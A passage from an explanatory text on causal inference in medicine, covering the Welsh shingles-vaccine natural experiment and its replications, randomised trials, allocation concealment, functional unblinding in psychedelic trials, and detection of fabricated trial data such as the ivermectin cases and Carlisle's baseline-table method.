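A negative control can also miss confounding if its outcome does not depend on the same confounders as the real one. Deaths from any cause before the season are a good choice, because frailty affects them as much as it affects deaths in winter. Using several control outcomes helps, since they may pick up different confounders. In the 1980s, Diana Petitti and colleagues noticed that women taking oestrogen as hormone therapy were less likely to die in accidents or by suicide or homicide. No one thought oestrogen prevented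 homicide, so the finding was an early sign that women who took it differed from those who did not.

### Born on 2 September 1933

*Association Between Herpes Zoster Vaccination and Dementia Risk*, a 2026 review, combined five studies and found 28% less dementia among people vaccinated against shingles than among others. But the vaccinologist Munro notes in *The truth about the shingles vaccine and dementia* that the influenza vaccine looks almost as protective in several datasets. Munro thinks such studies mostly measure differences between people who get vaccinated and people who don't.

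A *natural experiment* can avoid this problem. Researchers look for a rule or an accident that gave some people a treatment for reasons unrelated to their health. *A natural experiment on the effect of herpes zoster vaccination on dementia* (Eyting, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses such a rule from Wales. When the Welsh health service introduced a live shingles vaccine on 1 September 2013, it offered the vaccine for at least a year to people born on or after 2 September 1933. People born earlier never became eligible. Of those born a week too early, 0.01% received the vaccine, compared with 47.2% of those born a week later.

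People born a week apart should be almost identical in their wealth, education, frailty and attitude to doctors. Eyting and colleagues used the records of 282,541 people without dementia to plot new dementia diagnoses over the next seven years against week of birth. They fitted one trend to births before the cut-off and another to births after it, then measured the gap between the two trends at the cut-off. Being eligible reduced the chance of a diagnosis by 1.3 percentage points (0.2 to 2.7).

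Fewer than half of the eligible people had the vaccine, so its effect on those who did should be larger than the effect of eligibility. To estimate it, Eyting and colleagues divided the step in dementia by the step in vaccination. The figures above give 1.3/0.472, or about 2.8 points. They reported a reduction of 3.5 points (0.6 to 7.1), or about a fifth, because they used a narrower range of birth dates for this calculation, 91 weeks on either side of the cut-off instead of 134. Both ranges are defensible, but they give noticeably different estimates.

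In this design a confounder matters only if it changes abruptly at the same date of birth, as it might if another health programme had used the same cut-off. Eyting and colleagues checked for this with negative controls. They repeated the analysis for people born around 2 September in other years, when no step should appear, and found none. They also found no step in education, other vaccinations, statin use or other common diseases except rheumatological ones. Confounding of the kind that misled the influenza studies is therefore a poor explanation of the Welsh result.

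Other rival explanations are harder to rule out. The study measured diagnoses in medical records, not dementia itself. People with shingles visit a doctor, who may notice that their memory is failing, so a vaccine that prevents shingles could reduce diagnoses without preventing dementia. Eyting and colleagues reply that the vaccine prevented too few cases of shingles to explain the result. They estimate that vaccination reduced shingles by 2.3 percentage points and dementia diagnoses by 3.5, so fewer shingles visits couldn't account for the whole reduction even if every prevented case would have led to a dementia diagnosis. This argument is persuasive, though both estimates are imprecise. Eyting and colleagues also found that the dementia result changed little when they accounted for how often people used health services.

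Chance is another possibility, as they acknowledge. The p-value was 0.019, about as surprising as getting slightly fewer than six heads in a row.

The benefit was also much clearer in women than in men, although the vaccine prevented shingles about equally well in both. Eyting and colleagues point out that live vaccines often have broader effects in women, and that their results don't rule out a substantial benefit for men. Munro thinks a sex difference is unlikely for dementia and calls the explanations for it "scrambled". The difference would have been more convincing if the researchers had predicted it, but we can't conclude much from it alone because the estimates for men are so uncertain.

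Even if the vaccine did reduce dementia, the cut-off can't show how. The vaccine might stop the shingles virus from reactivating and damaging the brain, or it might change the immune system in a more general way. Eyting and colleagues found hints of both, so the hypothesis that the virus causes dementia needs further evidence.

### Replications, and one that failed

The same research group looked for other places where date of birth determined who could have the vaccine. Australia used a cut-off of 2 November 1936, and *Herpes Zoster Vaccination and Dementia Occurrence* compares people born on either side of it, using records from 65 general practices. Ontario had two cut-offs, which Pomirchy, Chung and colleagues (2026) used in *Herpes zoster vaccination and incident dementia in Canada*. People born before 1945 were never eligible, those born in 1945 had three and a half months to get the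 vaccine, and those born from 1946 onwards had more than a year (CIDRAP, *Analysis adds evidence that shingles vaccine prevents or delays new-onset dementia*).

| Cut-off | Follow-up | Reduction in dementia diagnoses with eligibility, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Wales, 2 September 1933 | 7 years | 1.3 (0.2 to 2.7) |
| Australia, 2 November 1936 | 7.4 years | 1.8 (0.4 to 3.3) |
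| Ontario, 1 January 1945 | 5.5 years | 2.0 (0.2 to 3.8) |
| Ontario, 1 January 1946 | 5.5 years | 2.0 (0.4 to 3.5) |

These results make chance a much less plausible explanation, provided the group would also have published a failure to find the effect. A confounder tied to one Welsh birth date can't explain them. Dementia in Ontario was also less common among eligible people than among people of the same ages in provinces without a vaccination programme.

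The Ontario effect is surprisingly large, however. The people there were in their early seventies, when dementia is much rarer than at 80, so a two-percentage-point reduction from merely being *offered* the vaccine is a bigger proportional effect than the Welsh one, and it appeared in less time. Better uptake or a greater benefit at younger ages might explain this, but a large effect on a rare outcome can also be a sign of a problem with the analysis.

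The Welsh group reported further benefits using the same cut-off. Michalik, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of herpes zoster vaccination on the occurrence of deaths*, applied it to death certificates from England and Wales, and Eyting and colleagues say eligibility averted about one in 20 deaths from dementia over nine years. *The effect of shingles vaccination at different stages of the dementia disease* also reports fewer diagnoses of mild cognitive impairment, and fewer deaths from dementia among people who already had dementia. Its Welsh data overlap with those of the original study, so this last result isn't independent confirmation.

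In June 2026 the epidemiologist George Davey Smith presented an analysis of 6.3 million people in England, which had introduced the same vaccine with the same cut-off. The analysis found a drop in shingles and no change in dementia. Prasad, in *The Shingles vaccine DOES NOT reduce dementia in England*, puts the drop in shingles at 0.12 percentage points over eight years and says the researchers could not explain the difference from Wales.

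Defenders of the vaccine can argue that the English study missed an effect on dementia because it used hospital records, which omit many people with the condition. Simpson (2026), in *Review of study that refutes shingles vaccine effect on dementia*, treats this as one of the study's main limitations. Munro replies that the same design detected the drop in shingles. This reply is weak because records can be good enough to detect an effect on one disease but not on another. The Welsh records, which included general practices, showed a drop in shingles about eight times as large, so the hospital records evidently captured only a small part of it.

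Munro's better reply is that restricting the Welsh analysis to hospital records didn't remove the effect. If English hospitals recorded half of all dementia cases, equally on both sides of the cut-off, a true drop of 1.3 points would still appear as about 0.65, which should be easy to detect with 20 times as many people as in Wales. The English result is also hard to reconcile with the death-certificate study, since about 95% of the people in that study lived in England. The two analyses cover largely the same population and use the same cut-off, so their results probably differ because of how doctors recorded dementia or the choices the analysts made. Munro reports Davey Smith's warning that this method gives researchers a great deal of freedom, including in how wide a range of birth dates to use.

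Munro concludes that the vaccine probably doesn't prevent dementia. *Efficacy and Effectiveness of the Recombinant Zoster Vaccine Against Herpes Zoster*, a 2026 review funded by the Norwegian and Swedish public health agencies, says only that causality remains uncertain. The review's more cautious view seems right. The English study is the largest and comes from outside the original group, but one null result from incomplete records doesn't cancel positive results from three countries. It does make a shared flaw in the earlier analyses considerably more probable.

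Researchers in Denmark are recruiting more than 100,000 people for a randomised trial that will count dementia cases over three years. The trial uses the newer recombinant vaccine, which contains no live virus, so even a clear result may not explain the findings for Welsh people born in September 1933.

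## Randomised clinical trials

In a randomised trial such as the Danish one, researchers choose at random who gets the treatment. A person's age, wealth, frailty or attitude to doctors doesn't affect the choice, so the groups can differ in these ways only by luck.

### What a random draw does

In the invented hospital, 400 patients received a new drug and 400 did not, and the drug went to 300 of the 400 younger patients. Suppose a computer had instead chosen the 400 drug patients at random. The drug group would then contain 200 younger patients on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. Even a fairly unlucky draw, with 214 younger patients in the drug group, would create a gap of only about six deaths between the groups if the drug did nothing, compared with 40 in the hospital's records. The draw would also divide patients with weak hearts, helpful relatives or undiscovered genes at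 random between the groups, without anyone having to measure these things.

Suppose the drug does nothing for anybody. The same 120 patients die whichever group they are in, and the draw only determines how many of them are in the drug group. The average is 60, with a standard deviation of about 5, and fewer than one draw in 10,000 would put 40 or fewer there. This calculation covers every possible draw, including those that put too many young or healthy people in the drug group. A small p-value therefore counts against pre-existing differences as well as other kinds of luck. The hospital's original p-value came from much the same arithmetic, but its patients had not been assigned to groups by a random draw.

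Randomisation deals only with differences that exist before patients are assigned to groups, so the calculation still needs auxiliary assumptions about what happens afterwards. One is that staff follow the random assignments, which did not always happen in PREDIMED, a Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet. Another is that analysts keep patients in their assigned groups. Regrouping patients by whether they took their capsules brings back the confounding that misled readers of the Coronary Drug Project.

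Researchers must judge outcomes the same way in both groups. Nobody is likely to misjudge a death, but a doctor who knows which patients had the drug may see improvement in a doubtful case.

Patients who drop out must not differ between the groups in ways that affect the result. Suppose a trial gives a useless drug to one of two groups of 400 patients, and 60 patients die in each group. If side effects cause 25 of the patients who die on the drug to leave the trial before their deaths are recorded, the recorded deaths would be 35 among 375 patients on the drug and 60 among 400 in the other group, with a p-value of about 0.02.

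Finally, the investigators must not report their results selectively. If they measure 20 independent outcomes of a useless treatment, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05. If they publish only that one, they will appear to have found an effect.

### Milk for 10,000 children

Orr (1928) reported in *Influence of Amount of Milk Consumption on the Rate of Growth* that Scottish children who drank milk at school grew about 20% faster than those who had a biscuit or nothing. When Gerald Leighton and Mabel Clark repeated the experiment, a doctor who did not know which groups had received milk ranked them by how well nourished they looked. The milk groups came first in five of his six inspections. In the sixth, somebody had chosen the best-nourished children as controls and given the milk to those who seemed to need it most.

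The same problem affected a much larger experiment that Leighton helped to run in Lanarkshire in 1930. The plan was to give 10,000 children three-quarters of a pint of milk a day for four months, raw for half of them and pasteurised for the other half, and to compare them with 10,000 controls at the same 67 schools. Teachers picked the groups by ballot or by alphabetical order. But if a group seemed to have too many well-fed or ill-nourished children, they could substitute others to balance it.

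Student (1931), the pen name of the statistician William Sealy Gosset, called this "a fatal mistake" in *The Lanarkshire Milk Experiment*. The controls started out heavier than the milk drinkers by about three months' growth and taller by about four months' growth, or 0.7 inches. A fair ballot of this many children should have left the average heights within about a tenth of an inch of each other. Student suspected that the teachers had unconsciously steered the milk towards poorer children, who would benefit most from it.

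Poverty could also have distorted the weights. Staff weighed the children in their indoor clothes, in February and again in June. Student estimated that older children's clothes weighed about a pound less in June, but poorer children probably had fewer winter clothes to leave off. The weighings would then have understated the weight gain of the better-off controls more than that of the milk drinkers. This would explain why the milk drinkers' advantage was larger, and varied more with age, in weight than in height. Boys who drank milk gained 8% more height than the controls and girls 10% more, with little variation by age. Their advantage in weight gain was 30% for boys and 45% for girls, and it ranged from about 10% in the youngest children to about 75% in the oldest, who had the most clothes to shed.

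The official report argued that the uneven start did not matter, because a child's initial height and weight were only weakly related to later growth. Student replied that this would be a good argument if the teachers had selected children by size, but that if they had selected by need, the milk might have helped those children more than it would have helped the controls. He thought milk probably promoted growth, but that because the allocation was flawed, this conclusion rested on "mere authority and guesswork".

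Elderton (1933) used the original record cards to pair milk drinkers with controls of the same sex and height, nearly the same age, and within eight ounces in weight. Among the boys, controls grew 0.72 inches, and their partners on raw milk grew 0.11 inches more but gained only about half an ounce more weight. The paired results support an effect on height, but children of the same size can come from very different homes. Senn (2022), in *Student and the Lanarkshire milk experiment*, doubts that adjusting for anything on the cards would remove the bias.

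Student proposed a cheaper experiment to compare raw and pasteurised milk. Investigators would find pairs of twins, toss a coin to decide which twin got raw milk, and weigh the children without clothes. He thought 50 pairs of identical twins would give more reliable results than the 20,000 children, at 1% or 2% of the £7,500 cost. He also suggested marking a fingernail on each twin to stop mischievous ones from playing tricks.

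*The Power of Twins*, a later paper, calculates that 143 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a height difference of 0.083 inches, compared with about 11,100 unrelated children. That calculation treats the twins as two separate groups. Comparing each child with its twin would need only about 73 pairs, given the same assumed spread, so Student's guess was reasonable. Using twins makes a small difference easier to detect, but it doesn't prevent biased selection. A teacher could still give the preferred milk to the thinner twin unless a coin toss decides, as Student proposed.

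### Envelopes held up to the light

Randomly assigning treatments from a list can still produce biased groups if the people enrolling patients know which treatment comes next. A doctor who expects the new treatment to be next can enrol a healthy patient and hold back a frail one until the placebo comes up. Every patient still receives the treatment the list assigned, so checking the list against the records would not detect the bias.

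*Allocation concealment* means hiding each patient's treatment assignment until the patient has irrevocably joined the trial. *Blinding* hides the treatment after that point from patients, doctors or the people who judge outcomes. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, notes that concealment is always possible, even when blinding is not.

Schulz (1995), in *Subverting Randomization in Controlled Trials*, asked doctors at more than 20 workshops whether they had ever worked out a treatment assignment in advance or seen someone else do it. After he promised anonymity, more than half of those at each workshop recalled at least one case. Many had worked on several trials, so this doesn't mean that half of all trials were compromised.

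Some doctors read the list of treatment assignments on a bulletin board. Others held envelopes up to a light bulb or felt their weight, and a few took opaque envelopes to the "hot light" in the radiology department. Some telephoned the central office and got the next few assignments at once. One doctor, who had failed to decode a set of numbered containers, found a colleague searching the principal investigator's files for the list and joined the search. Their motives were often innocent; one doctor, for example, wanted practice at a particular kind of hysterectomy.

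Doctors can sometimes predict assignments without seeing the list. Many trials assign patients in blocks, for instance giving each treatment to two of every four patients. If doctors learn each patient's treatment afterwards, they can always deduce the last assignment in a block, and sometimes the last two. On average, they can predict a third of assignments with certainty. Schulz recommends varying the block size at random and having someone who neither enrols patients nor judges outcomes prepare the list.

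*Empirical evidence of bias* (Schulz, Chalmers and colleagues, 1995) compared 250 trials from 33 meta-analyses of treatments in pregnancy and childbirth to estimate how much poor concealment matters. The researchers divided the odds ratio for the treatment effect in flawed trials by the odds ratio in sound trials of similar treatments. The result was 0.59 for trials with inadequate concealment, where 1 would mean no exaggeration.

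Later estimates are much closer to 1. *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* (Savović, Turner and colleagues, 2017) examined 2,443 trials. *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* (Wang, Parpia and colleagues, 2024) combined 41 such studies. The last column below converts each ratio into the risk patients would appear to have with a useless treatment if their true risk were 20%.

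| Source | Flaw | Ratio (95% interval) | Apparent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulz, Chalmers and colleagues | Inadequate concealment | 0.59 | 13% |
| Schulz, Chalmers and colleagues | Unclear concealment | 0.70 | 15% |
| Schulz, Chalmers and colleagues | Not double-blind | 0.83 | 17% |
| Savović and colleagues | Inadequate or unclear concealment | 0.92 (0.86 to 0.98) | 19% |
| Savović and colleagues | Inadequate or unclear blinding | 0.87 (0.80 to 0.93) | 18% |
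| Wang and colleagues | Inadequate concealment | 0.92 (0.88 to 0.97) | 19% |
| Wang and colleagues | Patients not blinded, and they report the outcome | 0.36 (0.28 to 0.48) | 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Assessors not blinded, and the outcome is subjective | 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) | 15% |

The effect of poor concealment may also vary by field. *Empirical evidence of study design biases in nutrition randomised controlled trials* found no exaggeration on average.

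Concealment may still be important despite the newer figures. Savović and colleagues grouped 143 trials with a high risk of bias from poor concealment with 1,267 whose reports were unclear. Many of the unclear trials may have concealed their lists properly, which would dilute the estimate. The comparisons between trials are also observational, so other weaknesses of badly run trials could confound them in either direction. An average exaggeration of 8% could come from a slight bias in every trial or a severe bias in a few, so we can infer little from it about any one trial.

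### Patients who can tell what they took

The largest exaggeration in the table occurs when patients know their treatment and report the outcome themselves. Trials of psychedelic and related drugs for mental illness are especially prone to this exaggeration, because the drugs have obvious effects and the main outcomes usually depend on how patients say they feel.

Lykos Therapeutics asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve MDMA, taken alongside psychotherapy, for post-traumatic stress disorder. It had positive results from two phase 3 trials, the large trials that normally precede approval. But according to Scientific American's *FDA’s Rejection of MDMA Psychotherapy for Trauma Draws Criticism from Psychedelic Experts*, most participants correctly guessed whether they had received MDMA or a placebo, which researchers call *functional unblinding*.

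As in the tofacitinib trial, patients' hopes could account for some of the apparent benefit. Patients who realise they have taken a placebo may also feel disappointed, which would widen the gap between the groups. Randomisation can't rule out this explanation, because the groups' expectations diverge as a result of the assignment.

The FDA's outside advisers raised the problem in June 2024, and the agency declined to approve the drug that August. HCPLive (2025) reports that the agency's letter, which became public in September 2025, also criticised missing safety data, limited evidence that the benefit lasted, and the number of participants who had used MDMA before. According to Clinical Trials Arena, Lykos had argued that there was a "very low likelihood" that unblinding could adequately explain the benefit. Reason's *Advocates of MDMA-Assisted Psychotherapy Complain that 'the FDA Moved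 the Goalposts'* (2025) calls the agency's concerns "puzzling".

A defender of such a trial can also reply that patients may guess correctly because the drug helped them. Suppose a drug has no noticeable side effects and relieves 70% of patients, compared with 30% on placebo. If everyone who improves guesses "drug" and everyone else guesses "placebo", 70% of each group will be right, even though expectation contributed nothing to the difference between the groups.

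This example also shows why comparing only patients who made the same guess doesn't solve the problem. Everyone who guessed "drug" got better, whichever treatment they had, and everyone who guessed "placebo" did not. The drug would look useless within both sets, even though it helps 40 more people in every 100. Patients guess after they are randomised, so sorting them by their guesses undoes the randomisation.

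The reply is sound in principle but less persuasive for MDMA or psilocybin (the active compound in magic mushrooms), because people usually notice these drugs' effects within hours.

### Separating the drug from the guess

Investigators can ask patients to guess which treatment they received on the day of the dose, before their depression or trauma has had much time to lift. If most guess correctly, their guesses must come mainly from the drug's immediate effects. That would establish that the patients had different expectations, but not how much those expectations changed the outcome. Asking patients before the dose how much they expect to benefit would help estimate that influence.

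Another approach is to use an *active placebo*, a substance that produces noticeable sensations but shouldn't treat the illness. A low dose of the drug can serve the same purpose, but if that dose has some benefit, the trial will understate the effect of the full dose. Either approach works only if enough patients mistake what they were given for the full dose, so investigators still need to record patients' guesses about which treatment they received.

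Assessors who don't know which treatment each patient received can prevent biased scoring, but they can't remove a patient's hope or disappointment. Investigators could give the drug under a general anaesthetic, so that patients don't experience its immediate effects. If patients still improved more than a placebo group, expectation would be a poor explanation. But a negative result would be ambiguous, because the conscious experience may be part of how the drug works.

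A small Swedish trial of psilocybin for depression used an active placebo. Hedrih (2026), in *A single dose of psilocybin eased depression within days*, reports that patients who took psilocybin rated themselves better than the comparison group for more than three months, but that the comparison group had largely caught up after a year. If many patients mistook the active placebo for psilocybin, the trial is stronger evidence than one with an inert placebo that expectation didn't cause the difference. The fading advantage doesn't show whether the drug or expectation produced it, because the effects of both can wear off and people often recover from depression in the meantime.

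Several other trials in 2026 had positive results. King's College London's *Promising results from first UK trial of psilocybin for depression* reports a significant improvement over placebo after one dose. Cara (2026), in *LSD Just Passed Its Biggest Test Yet for Treating Depression*, describes a phase 3 trial in which a form of LSD beat a placebo. Pinching (2026), in *Compass Pathways reports six‑month data confirming durable profile of COMP360*, covers a phase 3 psilocybin trial with nearly 600 participants with treatment-resistant depression.

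In November, Compass Pathways (2026) completed its application to the FDA, citing three successful trials with more than 1,000 participants in total. Parrish (2026) writes in *Will the first approved psychedelic become a blockbuster?* that Compass is competing with another developer, Usona, for the first approval of a psychedelic.

These results make luck a very poor explanation, but repeated success is weaker evidence against the effect of patients' expectations if those expectations can influence every trial in the same way. Suppose a drug that works has a 90% chance of success in each trial. If it doesn't work, there is a 50% chance that expectation is strong enough to produce success every time, and otherwise every trial fails. One success favours the drug by 1.8 to 1, and three successes by only about 1.5 to 1. A single success in a trial where patients couldn't tell which treatment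 they were getting would be more useful.

### What a sound trial supports

If its auxiliary assumptions hold, a trial with a small p-value supports the claim that *assignment* to the treatment changed the outcome among participants. If some people assigned to the treatment never took it, the effect on those who did may be larger than the effect of assignment, as with eligibility for the shingles vaccine in Wales.

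A trial doesn't show how a treatment works unless the investigators design it to. Psilocybin might relieve depression by acting directly on the brain, or because patients find the experience meaningful, and a comparison with an inert placebo can't distinguish between these explanations. Orr used extra groups to narrow down how milk might promote growth. One group received biscuits with the same energy content as skimmed milk and grew no faster than the controls, so extra energy alone was an unlikely explanation. Children who drank skimmed milk grew about as well as those who drank whole milk, so the fat seemed unnecessary. These inferences assume that the groups were comparable at the start.

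Results may also differ in people unlike the participants. Kuntz (2026), in *Psychedelic Trials Reveal Gaps Between Controlled Efficacy and Real-World Readiness*, notes that psychedelic trials often exclude people with other conditions, which many patients in ordinary clinics have. Even for the participants, a trial usually estimates only an average effect. If a drug lowers mortality from 20% to 15%, it may have saved five patients in every 100 and killed none, or saved eight and killed three, and the death rate would be the same either way.

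## Checking published trial data for fabrication and error

A randomised trial can support a claim about a drug only if the patients existed and the published figures describe them. Readers usually take this on trust, and so do researchers who combine trials in a meta-analysis.

In July 2021 Andrew Hill and colleagues published a meta-analysis of ivermectin, a cheap antiparasitic drug that many people hoped would treat COVID-19. In eleven randomised trials of moderate or severe illness, patients given ivermectin died at 0.44 times the rate of those in the control groups (95% interval 0.25 to 0.77). The p-value was 0.004, about the probability of getting eight heads in a row with a fair coin. Random allocation should have dealt with confounding.

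Ahmed Elgazzar and colleagues in Egypt had posted one of the trials as a preprint, without journal review. Scott Alexander's review *Ivermectin* reports that among the trial's severely ill patients, 2 of 100 died with ivermectin and 20 of 100 died without it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than 1 in 10,000 trials.

### Copied patients

Elgazzar and colleagues had protected their data with a password. Jack Lawrence, a medical student, guessed that it was 1234 and asked Nick Brown, who specialises in finding errors in numerical data, to look at the file. In *Some problems in the dataset of a large study of Ivermectin*, Brown (2021) reports that about 60 of the 100 records in the severely ill control group repeated other records in the same group, including the misspelling "coguh". Some copies differed from the originals in a letter or a number, which makes accidental copying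 and pasting an unlikely cause. The file also listed 31 June, a date that does not exist, as the day one patient left hospital.

The Medical Republic's *The watchdogs were asleep on the job* adds that a third of the people recorded as dying of COVID-19 had died before the trial began recruiting. Like the extra digits in Soal's target lists, these anomalies are much more likely if someone tampered with the data than if the drug works.

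The groups also differed more than random assignment would plausibly produce. Among patients with milder illness, 25 of the 100 on ivermectin had lost their sense of taste, compared with none of the 100 controls. Random assignment would put all 25 in the same group about once in 93 million attempts.

Brown found another warning sign in the preprint itself. It gave the severely ill controls an average hospital stay of 18 days, with a range from 9 to 25 and a standard deviation of 8. For numbers between $a$ and $b$ with mean $m$, the standard deviation can't exceed

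$$\sqrt{(m-a)(b-m)}=\sqrt{9\times7}\approx7.9$$

and it gets that high only if everyone stays for either 9 or 25 days. A reader pointed out that a figure of 7.5 would also round to 8, which allows a few more stays in between. The pattern is still bizarre for a hospital ward.

The preprint server Research Square withdrew the paper on 14 July 2021 because of plagiarism and anomalies in the data, according to Cruciani and colleagues' *Correction* to their own meta-analysis.

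Copied or impossible data can have an innocent cause. Another ivermectin trial was retracted by its authors after a BBC report. The Hospitalist's *Ivermectin–COVID-19 study retracted; authors blame file mix-up* gives their explanation to the journal, which was that they had analysed a file made for training a research assistant. If that is true, nobody meant to deceive, but the published figures were still not evidence about ivermectin.

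### The pooled result without the doubtful trials

Removing Elgazzar's trial did not make the benefit disappear at once. Retraction Watch's *Ivermectin papers slapped with expressions of concern* (2022) describes a journal's warnings about two favourable reviews. One review estimated that ivermectin cut mortality by 62%, and still found a 49% cut without Elgazzar's trial. But other trials were also doubtful. *Ivermectin under scrutiny*, a later meta-analysis, found a benefit only in trials with a high risk of bias, and its result also depended on whether it included an Iranian trial by Niaee and colleagues.

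Hill, Mirchandani and Pilkington retracted the first version of their analysis, then sorted the trials by quality in *Ivermectin for COVID-19* (2022). The table compares their figures with estimates from the other review and from *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection*, a 2026 meta-analysis of 40 studies.

| Trials | Death rate with ivermectin relative to controls (95% interval) |
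|---|---|
| Hill and colleagues, 2021, with Elgazzar | 0.44 (0.25 to 0.77) |
| The other review, with Elgazzar | 0.38 (0.19 to 0.73) |
| The other review, without Elgazzar | 0.51 (0.27 to 0.95) |
| Elgazzar alone | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.35) |
| Hill and colleagues, 2022, low risk of bias only | 0.96 (0.56 to 1.66) |
| 2026 meta-analysis, hospital patients | 0.94 (0.74 to 1.20) |
| 2026 meta-analysis, outpatients | 0.88 (0.55 to 1.42) |

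Adding Elgazzar's trial to the low-risk trials, with each weighted by its precision, would lower their pooled estimate from 0.96 to about 0.70. One false trial can therefore create much of an apparent benefit, and no significance test on the pooled result would reveal it.

The low-risk trials alone were weak evidence that ivermectin does not work, because their interval includes a 40% reduction in deaths. The 2026 figures are more informative for hospital patients, making a reduction of more than about a quarter unlikely.

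The 2026 meta-analysis included many more trials than the review by Maria Popp and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, and it also found no clear benefit from the drug. This weakens the case of those who still think scientists were wrong to dismiss the drug. Cato Institute (2026) argues that the Cochrane review was too selective about which trials it included. The complaint has some merit, because researchers who choose trials after seeing the results can bias a meta-analysis in either direction.

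### Did ivermectin treat worms?

*Comparison of Trials Using Ivermectin for COVID-19* (Bitterman, Martins and colleagues, 2022) proposed that ivermectin had saved lives in some trials without affecting the virus. In many hot countries people carry *Strongyloides*, an intestinal worm that ivermectin kills. Doctors often give COVID-19 patients corticosteroids, which suppress the immune system and can let the worms multiply out of control. That condition kills up to 90% of the people who develop it. Ivermectin would have given the patients assigned to it some protection that the controls lacked.

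If this is right, ivermectin did reduce deaths among the trials' participants, and the mistake was to conclude that it treats COVID-19.

Bitterman and colleagues excluded suspect trials and divided the remaining 12 by how common the parasitic worm *Strongyloides* was locally. In the four trials from regions where at least 8.1% of people carry it, the death rate with ivermectin was 0.25 times that of the controls (0.09 to 0.70). In the other eight, it was 0.84 times (0.60 to 1.18). The difference between the two sets of trials had a p-value of 0.03. *Strongyloides and COVID-19*, a 2023 review, describes the treatment of worms as a possible explanation for the pattern.

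The size of the effect is hard to explain this way. Suppose 16% of patients carry the worm, as in the Malaysian trial, and ivermectin removes all the extra risk. For the controls to die at four times the rate of the treated patients, untreated carriers would have to die at

$$1+\frac{4-1}{0.16}\approx20$$

times the rate of everyone else. If 1% of other patients died, about one carrier in five would have to die. The upper end of the interval, 0.70, needs a ratio of only about 3.7, which is easier to believe. The standard tests for the worm also miss many cases, so the true share of carriers may be higher.

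Steroids can't have contributed much in the Colombian trial, where only 3% of the ivermectin group and 6% of the controls received them. Bitterman and colleagues acknowledge that their trials had few deaths and that worms may be more or less common among trial participants than in the surrounding region. They took most of their prevalence figures from one worldwide estimate but used another source for the two Brazilian trials, one of which supplied a third of the patients. Regions with many worms also differ from other regions in many other ways, so this comparison between trials is open to confounding even though each trial was randomised. The worm explanation is plausible, but testing the participants for worms would have provided much better evidence.

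Alexander's review made the explanation popular. In *Ivermectin much less than you needed*, Alexandros Marinos objected to Alexander's methods, including his decision to cut 29 early-treatment studies to 11. In *Response To Alexandros Contra Me On Ivermectin*, Alexander conceded several errors, among them a misreading of an Israeli trial that had found less virus in patients on ivermectin.

### Groups that are too alike or too different

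Few researchers publish individual patients' records, but most trials report each group's average age, weight and other characteristics at the start. John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist, developed a way to check these *baseline* figures.

If participants are allocated at random, any baseline difference between groups is due to chance, so the p-values for these differences should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with 5% below 0.05 and 5% above 0.95. A run of very low p-values means that the groups differ more than chance would usually make them, and a run of very high ones means that they are too alike. People who invent data may make the groups too alike because they underestimate how much real groups differ by chance.

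Suppose a trial has 50 patients in each group and reports these averages:

| Characteristic | Group A | Group B | Standard deviation | P-value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (years) | 54.0 | 54.2 | 10 | 0.92 | −1.41 |
| Weight (kg) | 78.0 | 78.4 | 15 | 0.89 | −1.25 |
| Blood pressure (mmHg) | 132.0 | 132.2 | 16 | 0.95 | −1.65 |
| Heart rate (per minute) | 72.0 | 72.3 | 10 | 0.88 | −1.18 |
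| Cholesterol (mmol/l) | 5.20 | 5.22 | 1.0 | 0.92 | −1.41 |

No single row is remarkable. To combine them, the checker subtracts each p-value from 1 and finds the point on a standard bell curve with that much of the area to its left. These points are the scores in the last column. If the $k$ rows are independent, the combined score is

$$Z=\frac{z_1+z_2+\dots+z_k}{\sqrt{k}}=\frac{-6.89}{\sqrt5}\approx-3.08$$

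and random allocation would give a score this low, meaning groups this alike, only about once in 1,000 trials. Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables*, explain that Carlisle's version calculates each p-value in two or three ways and keeps the one that makes the row look least extreme.

Carlisle published his first major analysis in 2012, on 168 trials by the Japanese anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii, and found that random allocation was very unlikely to have produced their baseline figures. The Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists investigated and concluded that Fujii had wholly fabricated 126 papers. Journals have since retracted 172 of his papers. Carlisle's analysis justified an investigation, but the investigators still had to check whether the patients existed.

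In 2017 Carlisle applied the method to 5,087 trials from six anaesthetic journals and two general medical ones. If all the trials had been sound, 10% should have had combined values in the outer 5% at either end, but 15.6% did. Carlisle also considered explanations other than fraud, and the title of his paper refers to "data fabrication and other reasons".

### What else makes a baseline table improbable

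The calculation also relies on auxiliary assumptions, including that the rows are independent. But heavier patients tend to have higher blood pressure. If every pair of scores in the example had a correlation of 0.4, the combined score would be −1.91 instead of −3.08, and chance would produce a score that low in about one in 36 trials.

Rounding can make groups look too alike. If two groups' average ages are 53.6 and 54.4, a table in whole years shows 54 for both, and a calculation that ignores the rounding gives a p-value of 1 instead of 0.69.

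A misprint can make the groups in a genuine trial look too different to be explained by chance. The *standard error* of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of patients. With 50 patients in each group and a standard deviation of 10 years, it is 1.4 years. A two-year difference in average age between the groups then has an unremarkable p-value of 0.32. But if 1.4 is misprinted as the standard deviation, the checker gets a p-value of less than one in a billion.

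Klang and Olsson applied Carlisle's method to 568 trials from all areas of medicine that entered the PubMed database in February 2022. Of these, 26.2% fell in the outer 10%, and a mix-up between standard deviations and standard errors could explain about a fifth of the extreme results. They also recalculated the figures on the assumption that all the baseline characteristics in a trial were correlated:

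| Assumed correlation | Too alike (5% expected) | Too different (5% expected) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 18.3% |
| 0.2 | 6.0% | 16.9% |
| 0.4 | 3.3% | 13.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.1% | 10.4% |
| 0.8 | 1.1% | 8.1% |

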